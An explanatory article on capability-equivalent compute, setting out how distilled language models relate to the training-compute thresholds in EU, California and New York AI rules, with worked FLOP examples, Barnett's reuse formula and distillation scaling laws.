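# Capability-equivalent compute: measuring a distilled AI model by what it would cost to train from scratch

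## Why distilled models are a problem for compute thresholds

Capability-equivalent compute measures an AI model by the computation needed to train an equally capable model from scratch. It responds to a gap in recent AI laws in the European Union, California and New York. These laws identify powerful models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount, called a compute threshold. But a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the small model can be considerably more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Whether a law covers such a model depends on how its drafters chose to count training compute.

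### Training compute as an early sign of capability

A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. The text reaches it as tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. For every token the model first makes a prediction, the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, and costs roughly twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token, which gives the usual rule of thumb:

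training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and get about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The rule is an approximation for large models that use every parameter for every token. For models that send each token through only part of the network, only the active parameters should be counted, as the Commission noted in an earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025).

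Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, running at half of an assumed peak of 300 trillion operations a second, come to about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts any method if the provider judges the estimate accurate to within 30%.

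Scaling laws are the reason to regulate by training compute. They are fitted formulas that predict how good a model will be from its size, its data or its training compute. If developers keep their training recipe fixed and use more compute, the model's average error in predicting unseen text (its loss) falls smoothly, with diminishing returns. Researchers can therefore forecast a large model's loss by training a series of small ones. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on practical tasks, although that relationship is much less regular.

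Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued on this basis that training compute was the most suitable metric available for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. They meant it as a first filter. Compute is also practical to use because developers allocate it before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure is comparable across companies, as the research group Epoch AI pointed out in an essay written with Google DeepMind staff. No test score has all of these properties, since a model must exist before it can be tested.

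The same essay describes how the proxy has weakened. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text) made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, so counting the main run captured nearly all of it. Developers have since found ways to improve capability with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1 needed less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o, its probable base model, yet with more time to think about each question it scored 77% on a hard science test where GPT-4o scored 48%. Distillation weakens the proxy differently, because a scaling law holds for one training method, and a student model learns by another, with help from a model that has already been trained.

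### Two ways to distil a model

Distillation trains one model, the student, on material supplied by another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, because the goal is a model that is faster and cheaper to run.

In the first method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Both models read the same passage, and at each position the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney", 1% to "Melbourne", and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. The student produces its own probabilities, and the training software adjusts the student's parameters to narrow the gap between the two sets. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. It minimises −log q(correct token), where q is the student's probability, while distillation minimises −Σ p(v)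 log q(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability. The teacher's probabilities give the student far more information per position. The student learns that "Canberra" is right, and also that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and "banana" is not. This is a large part of why it can learn more from the same amount of text. The developer needs the teacher's raw scores, called logits, so in practice it must own the teacher or have a copy of its parameters.

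The second method needs only the teacher's written output. The developer collects prompts and has the teacher answer them, often several times each and with its reasoning written out. The developer then discards wrong or clumsy answers, sometimes most of them, and trains the student on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. Anyone who can query the teacher over the internet can do this, even if the terms of service forbid it, and the student's developer doesn't need to know how large the teacher is or what it cost.

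Sources differ on whether training on teacher-written text counts as distillation. Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for matching logits and classes teacher-written text as synthetic data. The first version of New York's AI statute used a wider definition. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, it covered any supervised training that uses a larger model, or its output, to make a smaller one of similar ability. The wider sense is more useful for counting compute, because with both methods the student draws on a teacher's training without repeating it. The narrower sense still matters when reading European documents, where different rules apply to "distillation" and "synthetic data".

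How much a student gains from distillation varies. The best-known early case is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That 3% is not a reliable guide to other models. BERT was small by current standards and did not hold conversations, and capabilities are easier to preserve in a student 40% smaller than its teacher than in one a tenth the size. The case does show that a student can keep most of its teacher's measured ability even when its own training uses a tiny fraction of the teacher's compute.

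Distillation is now routine. Meta trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth, which *GPAI Consultation*, by the German information institute FIZ Karlsruhe, describes as existing specifically for that purpose. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4, which is an unusually high share.

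### What the student's own count leaves out

Suppose a company trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, using a teacher with 70 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose also that the teacher processes each of the student's 2 trillion tokens once, either scoring it or writing it. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so running the teacher also uses compute.

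| Where the compute went | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 8 billion × 2 trillion | 9.6 × 10²² |
| Running the teacher over the student's text | 2 × 70 billion × 2 trillion | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | about 6.7 × 10²⁴ |

The student's own training is about 1.4% of the total compute. The compute in the middle row is easy to overlook, but it is nearly three times that of the student's training because each pass goes through a model almost nine times the student's size.

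Counting the whole 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP toward the student is defensible as a record of the resources behind it, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) broadly favours counting the teachers used for distillation. But that total overstates what the student can do, since 8 billion parameters will not hold everything that 70 billion learned, and a company that makes ten students from one teacher has not made ten models of the teacher's strength. Counting only the student's own training compute understates its capability if the teacher helped at all. The two figures differ by a factor of 70, and the from-scratch compute needed to match the student ordinarily lies somewhere between them. Capability-equivalent compute is an estimate of that amount.

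### How current rules count a distilled model

For the example student, the main thresholds work out as follows.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What goes into the count | Example student |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Compute that directly updates the model's own parameters | 9.6 × 10²², just under |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | The above, plus non-public synthetic data and reused weights, but not the teacher's training | About 3.8 × 10²³ |
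| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The training run and later modifications | 9.6 × 10²² |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | The same as in California | 9.6 × 10²² |

Under the AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act defines such models by their generality and gives no number. In July 2025 the European Commission added an indicative criterion, under which a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The example student falls 4% short of this first threshold. Training it on another 84 billion tokens, about 4% more text, would put it over, and the permitted 30% error in the compute estimate is several times larger than the gap.

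For this threshold, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". That plainly excludes the teacher's training. It also seems to exclude the compute used to generate text with the teacher beforehand, since the Commission includes synthetic data only in the broader count for systemic risk. Logit matching is less clear, because the teacher's forward pass produces the target for each update, and a regulator could argue that it contributes directly. Including those forward passes would raise the student's count to about 3.8 × 10²³ and make it a general-purpose model. The Commission's annex on counting has no example that settles the matter.

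The second EU line concerns the most advanced models, whose providers must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class above 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute, though providers may contest this. The count is wider than for the first line, because the European Commission tells providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discarded some of that data. If the developer in the example had generated ten answers for each one it kept, the teacher's passes would have used 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 2.8 × 10²³, and all of it would count. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable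 from other public text.

The European Commission lists compute used to train parent models in distillation among the items that "need not be included", and this exclusion decides most distillation cases. A provider must count the compute used to run the teacher, unless the resulting data are public, but may ignore the compute used to train the teacher. If a developer instead starts a student from existing parameters, such as a trimmed copy of the teacher, the compute that trained those parameters goes into the cumulative count. For example, if a teacher took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a student built from its trimmed weights would cross the 10²⁵ line at once. A second student, trained from random weights on the same teacher's outputs, could behave identically and stay far below the line.

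Secondary accounts conflict with the Commission's text on this point. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that a distilled version of a model above 10²³ FLOP must take the original model's compute into account. A provider following that advice would count 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the example student and treat it as general-purpose. The Commission's annex does not support this. Some of the confusion may come from the drafting. The European Commission's April 2025 consultation text counted synthetic data and reused weights but did not mention distillation in its section on counting, and FIZ Karlsruhe complained in its reply that nobody could tell whether distillation counted. That draft also set the general-purpose threshold at 10²² FLOP, and the example student's compute is nearly ten times that.

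The draft noted that a teacher's contribution is hard to count in practice, because a developer who buys data, or generates it with somebody else's model, often cannot know how much compute went into it or how many outputs the seller rejected. The Commission proposed to accept reasonable, documented estimates. Even a reasonable estimate of the compute used to train a commercial teacher could be off by a large factor, since the owner may never disclose the model's size.

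The European Commission can classify a model by its capabilities even when its training compute falls below a threshold. It allows that a model under 10²³ FLOP may "exceptionally" be general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Its *General FAQ* confirms that it can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A distilled model is an obvious candidate for either classification. But "significant generality", the test for the first, remains undefined, as DLA Piper observed, and the Commission has said only that it may take benchmarks into account in future. An official who suspects that the example student belongs above the line can therefore act on that suspicion, but has no agreed scale for demonstrating it.

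Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by fining providers of general-purpose models. EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The changes described in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, but enforcement against model providers went ahead on schedule. The guidelines on counting compute do not bind the courts, but they set out the interpretation on which the Commission will base its enforcement. The Commission has reserved the right to change its list of exclusions as technology evolves.

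In the United States, the thresholds are higher and the counting is simpler. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 introduced a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses the same threshold for foundation models, meaning broadly trained models that others can adapt to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). A student trained from fresh weights is not a modified version of its teacher in any ordinary sense, so its developer counts only the student's run.

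New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, briefly covered some distilled models because of their origin. It applied to models above 10²⁶ operations that had cost more than $100 million in compute, and to any model distilled from one of these if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. An early draft of California's vetoed SB 1047 had instead tried to cover models by their expected performance. Hochul signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that this version dropped both the dollar test and the distillation clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill as introduced that January, counts the original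 run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. A lawyer might argue that "modification" includes distillation, but that looks hard to win so soon after an express distillation clause was repealed. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The lost clause would have covered few students anyway. The teacher had to be a frontier model, and the example's teacher falls short of that standard by a factor of about 16. The clause also set a cost floor of $5 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that buys around 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, about 46 times what the example student needed. At the same price, the student's training run would cost about $110,000.

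## Defining the equivalent: what must be matched, and by what

New York's repealed clause covered a distilled model because of its origin. To cover the same model because of its abilities instead, and still use a threshold in FLOP, a regulator has to convert measured performance into training compute. This requires a series of models for comparison, all trained from scratch in the same way but with different amounts of compute.

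### The definition as an inverse

The common way of training is called the reference recipe. It fixes the architecture, the data and the training method. Write f(C) for the performance that the recipe reaches with compute C. Plotted against C, this is the reference curve. A developer planning a training run reads the curve forwards, from compute to expected performance. Capability-equivalent compute reads it backwards. If a model scores S, then

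equivalent compute = f⁻¹(S)

which is the compute at which the reference curve reaches S. Suppose the recipe yields 40% on some test with 10²³ FLOP and 50% with 10²⁴. Any model that scores 50% then has an equivalent compute of 10²⁴ FLOP, whether its developer trained it on web pages, on a teacher's answers or on a mixture. The model's training history does not enter the calculation.

The inversion works only where the curve keeps rising (or, if the measure is loss, keeps falling). If every model above 10²⁴ FLOP gets a perfect score, a student with a perfect score has an equivalent of at least 10²⁴, but the curve can't narrow it further. A student that beats every model on the curve can be given an equivalent only by extrapolating the curve. The safest wording is therefore "the least compute with which the recipe performs at least as well".

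*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) gives an early version of this definition for programs that learn tasks such as games by trial and error. Its measure, "intrinsic performance", is the minimum compute needed to train a model of any size in a given family to the same average score as the model being measured. The paper uses compute because game points are an uneven scale. In one game, reaching 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more. Tests of language models have the same defect, since ten extra points may need little compute in one part of the scale and a great deal in another.

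### Adjusted compute, compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

In Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), Matthew Barnett applied the idea to models that learn from other models. Barnett defined "adjusted compute", A, as the compute needed to train a model from scratch to the performance it reached with an earlier model's help, which is the same quantity as capability-equivalent compute. If C is the compute the developer actually used, reuse has helped when A/C is above 1. Barnett asked whether AI companies could speed up progress by recycling each model into the next, and did not discuss legal thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos applied the concept to the law in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

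The evidence Pistillo and Villalobos collected shows how easily A/C gets confused with other ratios. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60% less compute, which makes A/C 2.5. They also list students that are much smaller than their teachers or took much less compute to train. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, and MiniMA took 50 times less compute than its teacher, LLaMA2-7B. From cases like these they infer that reuse can reduce compute by up to about a factor of ten. But A/C can't be inferred from a student's size relative to its teacher unless the student also performs as well as the teacher, and most students don't.

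Compute-equivalent gain is a multiplier for a technique. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced it to compare improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompts, tools or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected dataset). They calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance.
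2. Apply the technique to a model trained with the same compute, and measure the better performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would reach the better performance without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

C′ is the improved model's equivalent compute, and the gain is C′/C. One case involves a verifier, a model that checks proposed solutions to mathematics problems so that the best one can be submitted. Researchers had people mark every step of the solutions used to train the verifier, instead of checking only the final answers, and results improved by 8 percentage points. With the old method, using about 200 times more pre-training compute had improved results by 20 points. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point improvement is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about eight.

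Davidson and colleagues' closest case to the example student is Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Training Orca took about 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, of which only about 2.5% was spent on learning from those explanations, and the result roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of tests. ChatGPT's training compute was not public, so they assumed that it lay between GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP and a tenth of GPT-4's estimated total, or 2 × 10²⁴. That gives Orca a gain of between 4 and 24, with a middle value of about 10, and an equivalent compute of around 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The range is this wide entirely because of uncertainty about a single comparison model, which a proper reference curve would greatly reduce.

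Effective compute comes from research on how quickly training methods improve. A given number of FLOP produces a better model today than it did five years ago, and effective compute counts that improvement as extra FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) builds it from "effective parameters" and "effective data", so that a better method counts as a larger model or a larger dataset. Effective compute is normally stated as a multiple of some baseline, as in Heim and Koessler's example of four times the effective compute of GPT-4, measured by test loss.

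Effective compute uses the same arithmetic as capability-equivalent compute, but it adjusts for better methods, while capability-equivalent compute is meant to adjust for a teacher's help. A badly chosen reference curve mixes the two adjustments. If an official compares a student trained in 2026 with a curve fitted to models from 2023, the equivalent will include three years of better methods as well as the teacher's help. Even a 2026 model trained without a teacher would have an equivalent above the compute actually used to train it.

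Two criticisms of effective compute also apply here. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, notes that the concept reduces progress to one dimension, even though a new method may help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this with experiments in which the measured gains depended strongly on the scale and on the reference point. A gain of 10 measured on a model of Orca's size therefore can't simply be applied to a model a hundred times larger. *GATE* also points out that methods may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they produce new ones, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates these two kinds of progress separately. Distillation mostly reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities. A student with an equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP performs like a model trained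 from scratch with that much compute, but its developer may be unable to train such a model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once built effective compute into its safety rules. The first version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic (2023) defined this as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques, and proposed to track it through measures such as loss on a test set. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was closer to the inverse definition. It defined a K-fold increase as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. The company planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but it called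 the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. It had no way to convert fine-tuning and better prompting into compute, so it reassessed models after six months' worth of such improvements.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer uses the measure, and the term "Effective Compute" appears only in its change log. A footnote uses a similar idea, "effective scaleup", which multiplies the increases in compute and algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both gives a ninefold scaleup. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and analyses a new public model separately if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than those it has already covered, but it does not define that threshold numerically. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4 as current.

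### Barnett's model of reuse

Barnett also proposed a formula for estimating adjusted compute without testing the model. It describes a chain of models, each of which learns from the one before:

Aₙ = Cₙ + s × Aₙ₋₁

Here Cₙ is the compute spent on training model n, and Aₙ₋₁ is the adjusted compute of its teacher. The reuse share, s, is the fraction of the teacher's compute credited to the student. Barnett wrote it as α and called it re-use efficiency. At s = 0 the student gained nothing from its teacher, and at s = 1 it gained as much as if it had repeated the teacher's whole training. The first model in the chain has no teacher, so its adjusted compute equals its real compute.

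Suppose that compute budgets grow r-fold from each model to the next. Replacing Aₙ₋₁ by its own formula, then Aₙ₋₂ by its own, and so on down the chain gives

Aₙ = Cₙ + s × Cₙ₋₁ + s² × Cₙ₋₂ + …

Each budget is the next one divided by r, so this becomes

Aₙ = Cₙ × (1 + s/r + (s/r)² + …)

For a long chain with s smaller than r, the sum in brackets approaches r/(r − s), which is the long-run value of A/C.

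In 2023 the compute used for large training runs was growing about 4.2-fold a year, and Barnett assumed one new model a year. The long-run ratio is then 4.2/3.2, or about 1.3, even with perfect reuse (s = 1), and 1.14 with s = 0.5. Including software progress raises the growth rate to 10.5-fold a year and lowers the ratio for perfect reuse to 1.1. Perfect reuse would multiply compute by around four only if budgets stayed flat and hardware alone improved, by about 1.3-fold a year. Barnett concluded that recycling would increase capabilities modestly at most.

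That conclusion depends on every student having a larger budget than its teacher. If a new model has 4.2 times its predecessor's compute, the predecessor has little to add, however well its knowledge carries over. Distillation for a small, cheap model reverses the proportions. The example's teacher used about 66 times as much compute as the student. Applied once, the formula gives

A/C = 1 + 66 × s

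and a reuse share of just 2% more than doubles the student's adjusted compute. The long-run ratio is of no use in this case. With r equal to 1/66 it turns negative for any s above 1.5%, because a chain of ever smaller models never settles at a steady value. The two results are compatible: reuse can do little for the largest models, which have no larger teacher to learn from, and a great deal for small ones.

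Barnett modelled the reuse of a model's parameters separately. In that version, the new model keeps all of its predecessor's adjusted compute, but it also inherits the architecture, so it benefits only partly from newer methods. Unless it can use nearly all of them, training from scratch is often better after a few rounds of reuse. For reused weights, the European Commission adds all the compute used to train them, which is equivalent to assuming s = 1. For a teacher's outputs, the Commission in effect assumes s = 0 and adds the compute used to generate the text.

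### Counting rules applied to the example student

The table below shows the results of applying one step of the formula, with the teacher's compute as Aₙ₋₁. It also includes the simpler rule of adding only the compute used to run the teacher over the student's text.

| Counting rule | Calculation | FLOP | Multiple of the student's own compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only (s = 0) | 9.6 × 10²² | 9.6 × 10²² | 1 |
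| Plus the teacher's forward passes | 9.6 × 10²² + 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²³ | 3.9 |
| Reuse share of 0.1 | 9.6 × 10²² + 0.1 × 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.3 × 10²³ | 7.6 |
| Reuse share of 1 | 9.6 × 10²² + 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 67 |

The last row is an upper limit and can't be right as a measure of capability, because the formula doesn't account for the student's smaller size and so gives it more compute than its teacher. Even so, 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so no value of s between 0 and 1 would put this student over it. The EU's lower threshold, 10²³, is so close to the student's own compute that a reuse share of 0.07% would be enough to cross it.

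Adding only the forward passes gives the same total as a reuse share of about 0.044, but this is a coincidence. Forward passes are a poor guide to capability because the compute spent on running a teacher depends on how much text it processes, not on how much the student learns. Discarding nine answers out of ten multiplies that compute by ten, but may make the student only slightly better. In an experiment cited by Davidson and colleagues, a small model learned to program from a larger model's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when the solutions were unchecked, and to 38.2% when a program verified them. Checking more than doubled the gain, although it takes very little compute.

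The reuse share has a different weakness, which is that nobody can observe it directly. Rearranging the formula gives

s = (student's adjusted compute − student's own compute) / teacher's adjusted compute

so anyone who wants to measure s must already know the student's equivalent compute, the very thing the formula was supposed to supply. For Orca, if GPT-4 is treated as the only teacher and its training compute as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the reuse share comes to about 0.04, with a range of 0.01 to 0.1. Applying that value to another student would be a guess. Barnett warned that the share might vary with a model's scale and with progress in methods, and it presumably also varies with the quality of the teacher's text and the student's capacity. The formula is useful for showing how much depends on s, but a regulator who needs a figure for a particular model will have to measure performance and use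 the inverse definition.

### Choices the definition leaves open

A model's compute equivalent depends on which test is used to measure performance. For Minerva, a language model fine-tuned on scientific papers, Davidson and colleagues calculated a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one set of school mathematics problems and 1,700 on a harder set. They considered some of their estimates implausibly high and blamed the straight-line assumption. But the gains would differ between the two sets under any reasonable curve, since a Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary model with 540 billion on the harder set, while one with 62 billion fell just short of it on the easier set. The equivalent also depends on the target level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy but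 every 0.67 months at 88%.

Distilled models are especially likely to give uneven results, because a student may improve only on the kinds of task its teacher demonstrated. Davidson and colleagues raise this possibility about Orca, although they found Orca remarkably general. A student trained on mathematics could have an equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP in mathematics and 10²³ in history, and a single figure would depend on how the assessor weighted the two. Heim and Koessler made the same point about effective compute, writing that it tracks risk only as well as the performance measure it is based on and can give a false sense of completeness.

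The reference recipe needs a date because better methods lower the compute required for any given score. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early draft of California's SB 1047 included one: it would have covered models expected to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations "in 2024". But the draft described the tests only loosely and did not specify whose training methods to assume, which matters because in any year the best laboratories get considerably more from their compute than average ones.

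The equivalent depends more than one might expect on whether the from-scratch model must be the same size as the student. Davidson and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the most efficient number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the compute. For the student's 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, this gives a model with about 26 billion parameters trained on 620 billion tokens. The student has 8 billion parameters and saw 2 trillion tokens. Developers often train small models for this long because they are cheaper to run, although this uses training compute inefficiently. If the from-scratch model may be any size, a model built like the student but without a teacher would have an equivalent somewhat below the 9.6 × 10²² FLOP used to train it. The first row of the table therefore slightly overestimates capability.

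Requiring the equivalent model to be the same size as the student causes worse problems than allowing any size, though it sounds fairer. More text improves an 8-billion-parameter model by less and less, and a good teacher might raise a student of that size to a level that no amount of ordinary text would reach, which would make its equivalent compute infinite. Allowing any size also suits a threshold better, because a threshold is meant to identify capable models whatever their size. Intrinsic performance and compute-equivalent gain are also based on the any-size version.

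The assessor must also decide how much computation each model may use when answering. AlphaCode solves programming problems by generating many candidate programs. According to Davidson and colleagues, a version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts, although the larger version had taken about 100 times more compute to train. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation when answering can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. Equal treatment could mean the same number of tokens per answer or the same number of FLOP, and these favour different models. If the example student's equivalent were 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP, the matching from-scratch model would have about 71 billion parameters by the same rule of thumb. For each token that model writes, the student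 could write nine with the same computation, and use them to reason at greater length or to try again.

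## Estimating the equivalent from loss

Inferring compute from a reference curve works best when the performance measure changes smoothly with compute, and loss is the smoothest measure available. The assessor measures the student's loss on text it has never seen, then takes a scaling law for models trained without distillation and solves it for the compute that would produce that loss. The algebra is exact, so errors come from the loss measurement and the choice of scaling law.

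To measure loss, the assessor runs the model over the test text and averages −log q(correct token), the same quantity that ordinary training minimises. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 1.96 nats corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.96, or about 7.1, which means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. An outsider who sees only a model's written answers has to predict its loss, because measuring it requires the model's token probabilities. A developer also has to predict the loss of a student that doesn't exist yet.

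### Predicting a distilled student's loss

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for this. The team, based mainly at Apple, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and had each student match its teacher's full probabilities. In some runs they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and data. In others they kept the student fixed and varied the teacher. They fitted the following law to 697 student runs:

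Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ/(d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′)^γ′

Lₛ is the student's loss and Lₜ is the teacher's. N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. L₀ is the loss the student would have reached on D tokens without a teacher, calculated from a separate law for ordinary training. The other symbols are fitted constants.

In the formula, a student's loss equals its teacher's loss plus a gap. The last bracket makes the gap shrink as the student gets larger or sees more text, with diminishing returns, so a student with unlimited size and training text would match its teacher exactly. The two factors before it make the gap widen as the teacher improves. The teacher's size and training data are not in the formula. In these experiments they affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long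 time was as good as a large one trained briefly if both had the same loss.

The law matches the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used in the fit. That accuracy is very good for planning a training run but less impressive for measuring a teacher's contribution, which may itself be only 2 or 3% of the loss.

### Where the teacher's advantage ends

If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation reaches a given loss with less compute than ordinary training, but past a certain training budget, ordinary training does as well or better. Busbridge and colleagues' explanation is that a model's size sets the same limit on what it can represent however it is trained. Ordinary training approaches that limit as the data grow. A teacher speeds up early progress, but a student that keeps imitating an imperfect teacher converges on an imitation of that teacher,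 and it reaches the limit only if the teacher has exactly the right strength. Larger students need more data to approach their limit, so the budget at which distillation loses its advantage grows with the student's size.

The paper also compares the compute that distillation and ordinary training need to produce a student of a given size and loss. For a student with 500 million parameters and a loss of 2.4, distillation needed roughly three quarters of the compute of ordinary training. For one with 10 billion parameters and a loss of 2.2, it needed about half. According to the paper, these figures include the compute used to train the teacher, but that contradicts its finding that ordinary training takes less compute whenever a developer must train a teacher for a single student. The figures probably include only the compute used to run the teacher. Near the lowest loss that a student of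 a given size can reach, distillation needs more compute than ordinary training.

The ratio of equivalent to actual compute therefore depends on how long the student trained. For the same student and teacher, the ratio can be two after a short run and close to one after a long one. The example student's run was long, at 250 tokens per parameter.

A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. In the formula, improving the teacher lowers the first term but widens the gap, and eventually the gap grows faster than the first term falls. Busbridge and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism in a simplified mathematical model, in which the teacher and student each build a target function from a set of components, and the student has fewer components. Once the teacher uses components that the student lacks, it gives less weight to those they share, so the student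 learns a weaker version of the function than it could have. They stress that the teacher's size is only part of the cause, because a teacher can also become too strong by training on more data.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found the same pattern with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens. They taught it with 24 different teachers and tested it on 11 collections of text unlike its training data. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 100 billion tokens lowered the student's perplexity on these by 8.9% on average, but the same teacher trained on 300 billion tokens lowered it by only 7.2%. Under Barnett's formula with a constant reuse share, the second student would be credited with three times as much of the teacher's compute as the first, although it performed worse. The share would have to fall by more than two thirds to fit this result.

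Lu and Liu's results also limit the claim that only the teacher's loss matters. When the student learned mainly from the teacher's probabilities, the teacher's loss predicted the improvement on held-out text from the training collection, whatever the teacher's size. On other kinds of text, teachers with the same loss but different sizes gave different results, often better with smaller teachers. Lu and Liu also usually got better students by mixing the teacher's probabilities with ordinary next-token training. The Apple team used the teacher's probabilities alone and found that mixing made little difference unless the teacher was weak. A predicted loss is most reliable when the student's training method and the assessor's test text resemble those in the study behind the prediction.

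### The curve for ordinary training

The best-known scaling law for ordinary training comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

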